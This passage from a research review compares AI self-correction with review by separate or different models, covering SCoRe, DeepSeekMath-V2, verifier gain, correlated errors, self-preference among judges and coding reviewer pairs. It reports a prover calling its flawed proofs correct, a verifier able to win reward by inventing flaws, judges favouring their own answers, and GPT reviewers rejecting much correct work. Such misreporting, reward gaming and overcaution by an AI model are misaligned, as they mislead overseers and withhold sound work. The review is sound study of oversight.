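| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
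| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points, but raised it by 4.4 points after SCoRe training. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, so training mostly made the model less harsh. By contrast, when Gemini 1.0 Pro was trained with SCoRe for code, its gain from revision on HumanEval rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points, mainly because the fix rate rose from 17% to 32%.

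The practical benefit in maths is smaller than the change in self-correction suggests. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model only to answer in one attempt, it got 61.8% right, compared with 64.4% after two attempts when they trained it with SCoRe.

In the SCoRe experiments, learning to repair another model's work didn't guarantee that a model could repair its own. Training Gemini to imitate corrections raised its success at fixing incorrect programs written by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost the same as the 60.6% reached with SCoRe training. But when the imitation-trained model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while the SCoRe-trained model's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

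### Rewarding candour about one's own proofs

SCoRe rewards correct answers, so it works only when a program can recognise them. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare, and a model can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported that when their proof-writing model was asked for a proof and an assessment in one reply, it tended to call its proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. They used that verifier to train the model to assess its own proofs.

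Experts graded proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and gives a grade. If its reply has the required format, its reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its grade and *s* is the expert's. A verifier that gives a bad proof the right grade therefore gets the full reward even if the flaws it describes don't exist.

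**The meta-verifier.** Experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. It checks whether the reported flaws are real and justify the grade. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, which removed the reward for reporting imaginary flaws. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate.

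**The author.** The author now writes a proof followed by an assessment of it, using the verifier's grading rules. The verifier grades the proof, and the meta-verifier's method scores the assessment. For a reply in the right format, the reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

where *s* is the verifier's grade for the proof, *s*′ is the author's own grade, and *m* is the score for the quality of the assessment. The table shows the highest possible rewards, with *m* = 1.

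| Verifier's grade | Author's own grade | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a flaw always brings a higher reward than denying it. But a sound proof receives at least 0.76 whatever the author says about it, which is more than any flawed proof can receive. The author therefore can't increase its reward by writing a bad proof and admitting the flaws. Its best strategy is to find the flaws, repair as many as it can and report the rest.

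As the author improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new training examples. To label them, the verifier analyses each new proof several times, and meta-verification checks the analyses that report flaws. The proof gets the lowest grade from any analysis if enough of the analyses that gave that grade pass the check. If no valid flaw is found, it gets full marks. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. The author also starts each round from the verifier's weights, so one model learns both to write proofs and to check them.

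On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained author's proofs improved as it revised them up to seven times using its own assessments. When it picked the best of 32 proofs by its own grades, the chosen proofs were also better than average. The team's verifier graded the proofs in this test, so an error that both models overlook would not lower the grades. Human experts graded the competition results, which included full solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

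Those competition results didn't depend on the author's honest self-assessment alone. The system started with 64 proofs of each problem and had the same model write 64 verification analyses of each proof. It then revised the best proofs to address the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues also don't report a version trained without the reward for self-assessment, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

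### Role, instruction and training as separate causes

In Rajasekaran's project, the evaluator was a separate agent from the start but became strict only after changes to its instructions, so separation alone wasn't enough. Separation may still have been necessary, because the same instructions might have failed in the generator's own conversation. Khullar and colleagues give a reason to expect that failure, since they found that judges assessed their own patches more accurately in a new context, even without a harsher prompt.

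Training can make a model a much better critic even when its role stays the same. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both reviewed code as outsiders, and CriticGPT was much better at it. SCoRe's model revised its own answers both before and after training, and went from making them worse to improving them. An author's leniency towards its own work is therefore at least partly a product of training. But training an author this way required a reliable outside judgement of its work. SCoRe used answer keys and tests, and DeepSeek used a separate verifier.

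Most users can't train a model, so they can choose only where the review happens and what instructions to put in the prompt. They can, for example, ask the authoring model to trace the working-days loop through a test case without using a second agent. To measure what a second agent adds, an experimenter could give the same model the same severe prompt, scored examples and tools in both the author's conversation and a fresh session, then count the real flaws it reports and the correct work it rejects in each.

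## A different model as attacker, and the errors models share

A fresh session hides the author's explanations from the reviewer, but the reviewer still has only the author's knowledge. If a model wrote `<` in the working-days function because it treats that comparison as including the last day, the same weights will probably make the same mistake in a new conversation, however strict the instructions. A model from another developer may have learned the rule correctly, but it may also have learned the same mistake, since developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on output from one another's models. The benefit of using a different model therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how often it is wrong in the same places as the author.

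### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to graduate-level science questions. A verifier received a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned about them, and labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The solution came from the verifier itself, from another model in its family (such as a larger Qwen3), or from a model in a different family. In all three settings the verifier received the solution as material to judge, so "self-verification" here is closer to a model reviewing its work in a fresh session, with the original request supplied, than to a model rereading its own turn.

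Since a verdict alone changes no answer, Lu and colleagues asked what happens if the solver keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. Let *a* be the solver's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and *w* the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is its rate of false acceptance. Out of all answers, *at* are right and accepted, and (1 − *a*)*w* are wrong and accepted. The precision of the acceptances is therefore

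precision = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

and the verifier gain is that precision minus *a*.

If a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers will accept 54 of those 60. If the verifier also accepts half of the 40 wrong answers, 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73%, a gain of about 0.13 over the solver's accuracy. If it accepts only a fifth of the wrong answers, 54 of 62 are right, or 87%, a gain of about 0.27.

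The same quantity can be written as

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *w*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*w*)

This form shows that the gain is positive only if the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, so a verifier that accepts everything adds nothing. The gain also shrinks as the solver improves. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones adds 0.13 to the accuracy of a solver at 0.6, but only 0.04 to that of a solver at 0.9.

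Verifier gain is a limit that resampling may not reach. Suppose the solver always gets the same 60 of 100 problems right and the other 40 wrong. The formula still gives a gain of 0.13, but resampling leaves accuracy at 60% because the solver never produces a right answer to those 40 problems. The user then gets the gain only by discarding rejected answers. Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that it predicted the measured improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three.

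### Its own answers and other models'

On average, verifiers helped least when they checked their own answers, slightly more when they checked answers from other models in their family, and most when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

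Part of this pattern would appear even without bias. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, which leaves little room for improvement, while many of the answers it receives from other families come from weaker solvers. Its own wrong answers also come from the problems it finds hardest, where it is least able to judge anyone's work.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They converted the solutions of 12 smaller models into numerical representations of their meaning and calculated how similar each pair of models was. The more similar the solver and verifier, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within families and between them. Among the 108 pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. This is a correlation, and the accuracy of the two models could explain some of it, but it suggests that whether two models come from different developers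 is only a rough guide to whether their errors will differ.

Two model families trained to reason at length, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from verifying their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models already check their work while solving the problem, so they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". Such phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases don't prove that a useful check followed, but their frequency fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models recover from most errors in their own turn. Asking these models to check again may therefore repeat work they have already done.

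Post-training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2 points and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points. Both families then accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but they became better at verifying answers from other model families.

In every setting, the benefit of verification depended on the type of task. Verification added most on Sudoku, satisfiability problems and school and competition maths. It added less on questions that depend on knowledge of facts or science, and on matrix multiplication, where the models couldn't easily check a product without recomputing it. A different model has the same difficulty checking facts as the authoring model, although it may know facts that the authoring model lacks.

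### Correcting someone else's solution

Lu's verifiers gave only verdicts. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models criticise a solution and correct it in the same reply, then scored the corrected answer. They used the same critique prompt for a model's own solutions and for solutions collected from other models. The questions came from eight sets, five of them in maths. The table gives average accuracy.

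| Model | Solving the problem directly | After criticising its own solution | After criticising other models' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Of the six models, only o1-mini, the one reasoning model, improved its own solutions. All six improved the other models' solutions, by 5.1 to 15.6 points. These gains are weaker evidence for using an outside critic than they seem, because the other models' solutions were chosen so that half were wrong, which left more room to improve. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, so self-critique could raise its score by at most 5.1 points. When it criticised the other models' GSM8K solutions, the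 score could rise by up to 50 points.

A better baseline is the critic's own accuracy when it solves the problem from scratch. Four of the six models scored lower than this after criticising another model's solution, though Llama's difference was tiny. Much of the improvement in the other models' solutions may therefore come from the critic's ability to solve the problem rather than to find the flaw. Outside critics can also make solutions worse, as all six models did on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Qwen2.5-72B reduced accuracy there from 50% to 26.8%.

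The exception for o1-mini also calls for caution. Self-critique raised its scores most on college maths, by 24.0 points, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, by 19.4. Its first answers on both sets had scored far below those of every other model, including models it beat elsewhere, so self-critique may have been fixing badly presented answers. Self-critique lowered its scores by 23.1 points on GPQA and by 28.0 on the science and engineering questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects.

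### When two models are wrong together

If two models' errors were unrelated, a second model would catch many of the first one's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' errors are related, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

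When two models both missed a HELM question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. In an extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

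Models with unrelated training can still agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because question writers usually include one wrong option that looks more plausible than the rest. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models seem to share an error. The cause hardly matters when choosing a reviewer, though, because a reviewer that would have chosen the authoring model's wrong option will tend to approve it.

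Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared companies. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company or an underlying architecture mattered more than accuracy. Choosing a capable reviewer therefore tends to conflict with choosing one that fails differently from the author.

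Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

How much does a less correlated reviewer help? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the simplest case, in which two models judge the same false claims. If the first accepts a share *p*₁ of them, the second accepts *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

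*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the excess due to correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. By chance alone, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, the overlap is about 10%. A less similar second model that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces the overlap to about 8%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, the overlap falls to about 6%.

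The correlations in this example come from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims accepted by both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

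These results concern short factual claims and internal signals, not written reviews of long work, where reviewers' objections might overlap less. Still, they suggest that a user should look first for a reviewer that makes few errors on the task, and only then for one from another model family. Shared errors also limit larger panels. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli (2026) in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

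Checking for contradictions can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models each accept both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, each must have accepted a false claim. After correcting for a general tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that pairs of models accepted in their written answers. It can't expose an error when both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

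### Song's outside reviewers

On longer work, a reviewer lists objections, and two reviewers with similar scores may still find different flaws. Song measured this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors from the Cross-Context Review experiment. The study covers 900 reviews, 90 in each of ten conditions. Four conditions used Claude Opus 4.6, which had also written the artifacts. The other six used three outside models, each with and without the original request. The table gives F1 for the outside reviewers and for fresh sessions of Claude.

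| Reviewer | Request and work | Work alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a fresh session of Claude was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than a fresh session of Claude. Its best score was no higher than the 27.1% Claude reached when reviewing the work in the conversation that produced it. An outside model less capable than the authoring model can miss enough errors to cancel the benefit of its independence.

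Withholding the request raised the scores of the weaker outside reviewers but not that of GPT-5.4. This pattern depends on Song's exclusion of the 14 reviews that failed to run, eight of which were by Flash without the request. If the failures count as reviews that found nothing, Flash's improvement falls from 3.0 points to 0.9, and GPT-5.4 also improves by 0.9.

In the first run, with only the work to review, a fresh session of Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched 85 (56 + 64 − 35), or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together matched only 64, or 42.7%, a statistically significant difference.

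But GPT-5.4 had matched 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude sessions combined. To test the value of mixing models, the mixed pair should therefore be compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 artifacts with complete records, the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair matched 82, a difference of 4.1 percentage points that is not significant. Much of the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

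The combined total of 85 is also lower than it would be if the two reviewers' findings were unrelated. Claude matched 56 of the 150 errors, or 37.3%. If its matches were independent of GPT-5.4's, it would have matched about 24 of the 64 errors GPT-5.4 matched, and the total would have been 56 + 64 − 24 = 96. The actual overlap was 35, so the total was 11 lower. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models share a particular weakness, since some planted errors are easier to find than others. Together, the two reviewers left 65 errors unmatched, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

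Changing the model changed which errors the reviews found. The errors found by Claude and an outside model overlapped by 37% to 46% on average, less than those found by two fresh sessions of Claude. The overlap was lowest with Flash, partly because Flash found fewer errors. These comparisons count only planted errors, so they leave out the false objections that a second review also adds.

The best pairing's score is partly luck, because it used by far the best of Claude's three runs. Across the runs, mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%. Song also reanalysed published data on errors that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had made on their own, with Claude 3 Opus as the outside reviewer. In that data, a mixed pair did not detect noticeably more of the wrong responses than two reviews by the authoring model. Those models are much older, and the reviewers only had to flag a response as wrong, but the result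 is a reason not to rely on the 14-point advantage for errors that models make on their own.

### Code, documents and the reviewer's own mistakes

On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, and the best outside reviewer reached 37.2%. The outside reviewers did better on technical tutorials, where all six outside conditions scored between 30.1% and 42.1% and all four Claude conditions scored between 17.4% and 24.5%. Song guesses that the model that wrote the code understands it better, while a different model has different expectations of a document.

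The scoring may have contributed to the reversal. The program could match objections to code by line number, but for prose it relied more on Korean keywords, which may have put Claude's English reviews at a disadvantage. Language can't be the full explanation, because the Claude conditions with mostly Korean reviews also scored poorly on tutorials. Ten artifacts in each category are too few to settle which reviewer to choose, but the reversal is a reason to test reviewers on the kind of work they will see.

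An outside model is also wrong about some things that the author has right. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms, or 9.4%, to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool the author had used did not exist. This classification came from a keyword search and nobody checked it by hand, but the problem should be easy to reproduce, because a reviewer whose training data ended earlier than the author's has no record of a function added to a library in between. A reviewer with the same weights as the author would rarely make that objection, but it would also rarely catch a function that really is invented.

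Changing the instructions can also diversify findings. In a small security audit, Song had three models examine two programs from the perspectives of an attacker, a defender and a designer. On average, findings overlapped by 22.8% when one model took two perspectives, and by 15.2% when two models took the same perspective. Nobody confirmed which findings were real, so the low overlap might only mean that each review raised different false alarms.

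### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A different model could also help because models acting as judges often favour text that they, or similar models, generated. Unlike self-attribution bias, this self-preference can appear in a new conversation that gives no sign of who wrote the text, so starting one wouldn't remove it.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles without being told who wrote them. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew in proportion to how well they recognised it.

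In another test, Panickssery and colleagues labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set. The judges were also unreliable when the two summaries changed places. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

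A judge may prefer its own work because the work is better. *Beyond the Surface*, another study of self-preference, raises this objection to comparing raw scores, and summaries offer no objective way to settle it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used maths, factual questions and code, where the right answer could be checked. When exactly one of two maths answers was right and the strongest models chose their own, their choice was correct about 95% to 97% of the time.

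The same models judged poorly when their own answers were wrong. On maths problems where Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and another model was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models tended to do this more often when they were wrong, although they were wrong less often. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the problem.

Even this result doesn't show that the judge favours its own writing. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and would then reject it whoever wrote the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it over the right one. Only the difference between this rate and the rate for the judge's own wrong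 answers counts as self-preference.

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers 30.0% of the time and other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more often. Some self-preference remained in larger models. On a set of open-ended requests, it was close to zero for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter version.

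Most apparent self-preference therefore comes from the problem described at the start of this section, that a judge without the knowledge to answer a question often lacks the knowledge to grade an answer to it. An outside model helps with this only if it has knowledge the authoring model lacks.

Precise criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether programs would pass specific tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when programs failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own programs as for those by unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it made very few such mistakes about other models' code. Another reason may be that a model that misunderstands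 a problem when writing a program can misunderstand it again when judging the program. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on a test of instruction-following but did not eliminate it.

Hiding the author's name does not stop a judge from favouring its own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even though it wasn't told which answer was its own. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect. The judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own, so another model from the author's family may be no more neutral than the author itself.

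### Research agents grade one another's papers

Self-preference can still be a small part of the difference between two reviewers. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) each write 39 computer science papers from start to finish, including the experiments. Each agent then reviewed all 117 papers and scored them from 0 to 10, with access to the code and results.

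| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers | Average score given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.95 |
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.89 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.69 |

The reviewers differed far more in overall severity than in how they treated their own work. Kimi Code's scores averaged 2.8 points higher than Codex's. Kimi Code scored its own papers lowest of the three groups, but the 5.0 it gave them was still higher than any average score Codex gave. If a developer replaced Kimi Code's self-review with review by Codex, the papers' scores would fall from 5.0 to 1.9, and the developer could easily mistake Codex's greater severity for a correction of self-preference.

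Claude Code and Codex each scored their own papers highest. Claude Code's scores are little evidence of self-preference, because it rated its papers 0.6 points above Codex's, and Kimi Code, which wrote neither group, rated them 0.5 points above. Codex reversed the order and rated its own papers one point above Claude Code's.

That may have been favouritism, or Codex may have had good grounds. Zhang and colleagues inspected the papers and found results or settings that didn't match the underlying files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. A reviewer that penalises such mismatches heavily would rank Codex's papers first whoever had written them. The researchers also judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference, which makes the low scores Codex gave look more accurate than the high ones Kimi Code gave.

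## Writer and reviewer pairs on programming tasks

In 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets programmers run its coding agent, Codex, from inside Anthropic's Claude Code, where it can review Claude's work. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Codex Plugin for Claude Code*, lists three uses: a standard review, a "more skeptical adversarial review", and handing a task over to Codex. The plugin uses the copy of Codex already on the user's computer, with its existing login and settings, so it needs little setup. The announcement includes no data on how often these reviews improve the code.

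Programming tasks are a good place to measure that, because hidden tests can show whether the final program works.

### Two models in both roles

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer. The test used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competitive programming problems, all newer than the models' training data. The writer received a problem and returned a Python program. The reviewer received the problem and the program, and was told to look for bugs, missing edge cases and inefficiencies. It could not run any code, and it returned a final program, which could be the original.

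Xiang and colleagues call it self-review when a model reviews its own program in a new call that contains the problem and the draft, labelled only as a "submitted solution". No model reviewed its work in the conversation that had produced it, so the experiment compares two kinds of separate reviewer with no reviewer.

| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
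|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | | | $0.190 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | $0.312 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | $0.443 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | | | $0.226 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | $0.389 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | $0.382 | 118 s |

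Both reviewers improved Codex's drafts significantly. Codex's own review had a fix rate of 64% and a harm rate of 7%, compared with 79% and 6% for Claude's. Because there were 33 wrong drafts to fix, Codex's review could have broken a quarter of the working programs before it did more harm than good.

Claude's drafts left almost no room for improvement, since 106 of the 116 programs already worked. As reviewers, Claude and Codex each fixed 3 of the 10 wrong programs. Claude also broke 3 working programs, which left the total unchanged. Codex broke 13, which lowered the total by 10, a loss that was just statistically significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests).

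Codex broke 12% of Claude's working programs and 7% of its own, but the counts are so small that the difference may be chance. Even at 7%, Codex would have broken about 8 of Claude's programs while fixing 3. There is also reason to expect a weaker reviewer to do more damage, because a model that can't solve a problem may well mistake an unfamiliar correct solution for a wrong one. At least 23 of Claude's working programs solved tasks that Codex had failed when working alone.

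Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex's work rather than the reverse. They acknowledge that the two models' initial pass rates differ so much that the design can't fully separate the effect of who reviews whom from the effect of ability. When they compared the two mixed pairings directly, the difference between 104 and 96 passes was not significant.

### Reviewing or solving again

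Because the reviewer returns a whole program, a strong reviewer can ignore the draft and solve the task from scratch. Claude passed 106 tasks when it worked alone, two more than when it reviewed Codex's drafts. Its success as a reviewer therefore doesn't show that it found any flaws.

Codex's review of its own drafts is better evidence that reviewing helped. Codex passed 98 tasks after review, but if it had solved every task from scratch a second time, it should have passed about 83 again. Either the draft or the reviewing instructions must have helped in a way that a second attempt would not.

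Some of that contribution may have been formatting. In one case that Xiang and colleagues inspected, Claude fixed a Codex draft by removing the code fences, the marks that set off code from ordinary text, because the testing program couldn't read the draft with them in place. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many other fixes were like this. If there were many, Codex's 71.6% understates its programming ability and the review gains overstate the number of bugs found.

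They also read a sample of cases to see how the reviewers had changed the drafts. They thought Codex tended to discard the writer's approach when uncertain, while Claude tended to keep it and repair one detail. In one harmful case, Codex replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure, and the program failed the hidden tests. The evidence for this contrast is thin because they did not count rewrites. Their table of cases also lists their example of Claude's careful editing as a repair Codex made to its own draft. Claude broke one of its own working programs by changing how the program handled a boundary case.

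The reviewer's instructions may have encouraged unnecessary changes. The reviewer had to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs and always had to produce a final program, so it never had to decide separately whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer make that decision first and telling it to keep the writer's structure when in doubt. The plugin already separates reviewing the work from handing it over, so the losses in this experiment may not apply to it.

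### What the second model cost

Codex's review of its own work cost an extra $0.12 a task, or about $0.95 for each additional task passed. Claude's review of Codex's work cost an extra $0.25 a task, or about $1.40 for each additional task passed.

Switching the writer from Codex to Claude was far cheaper than adding a reviewer. Claude alone passed 23 more tasks than Codex alone and cost less than $0.04 more per task, or about $0.18 per additional pass. It also passed slightly more tasks than Codex reviewed by Claude, at about half the cost and in less time. On these problems, a second model was worth paying for only if Codex had to write the draft.

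That result holds for one pair of models, on short self-contained programs, with a reviewer that couldn't run code. Both companies have since released stronger models. In a large project, a reviewer may also find problems that a pass or fail mark on one program doesn't capture, such as hard-to-maintain code.

### Ten models judge finished work

A reviewer that has to accept or reject a program can't improve its score by rewriting the program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested reviewers this way on work from its benchmark of coding agents. In the benchmark, an agent works through 20 successive requests on a real open-source Python project and submits each one when it considers the work finished. Hidden tests then check whether the work is correct, but the agent doesn't see the results.

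From these runs, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models. They matched each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, for 2,180 implementations in all. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180. The reviewer worked in a fresh container, and the project's history did not show who had written the code. It could write and run tests before accepting the code, rejecting it or abstaining.

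The reviewer had no access to the author's conversation, and nine tenths of the code came from models other than the reviewer. This is about as much separation as a user can arrange. The table shows six of the reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong implementations accepted | Correct implementations rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
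| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Seven of the ten reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, the GPT models, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Overall, 53% of the verdicts were right.

Strictness did not make the GPT models better judges. GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of wrong implementations and 58% of correct ones. Its published rates imply that it gave opposite verdicts on the correct and wrong implementations in roughly one pair in six, and in nearly half of those pairs it rejected the correct one and accepted the wrong one. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, judging 18.8% of pairs correctly and reversing the verdicts in only about 4%. Its rejections therefore carried some information, but it accepted both implementations in most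 pairs.

Suppose an author implements 80 of 100 requests correctly, and the reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 would accept about 74 of the correct implementations and 15 of the wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted work would be correct. GPT-6 Astra would accept about 33 correct implementations and 8 wrong ones, so the share of correct work would rise only slightly, to just over 80%, and the user would lose about 47 correct implementations.

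Whether such strictness is tolerable depends on where the reviewer is used. OpenAI considers over-sensitive checks acceptable while training a model, but says a reviewer in everyday use must above all earn developers' trust. Developers would soon stop trusting a reviewer that rejected more than half of all correct work.

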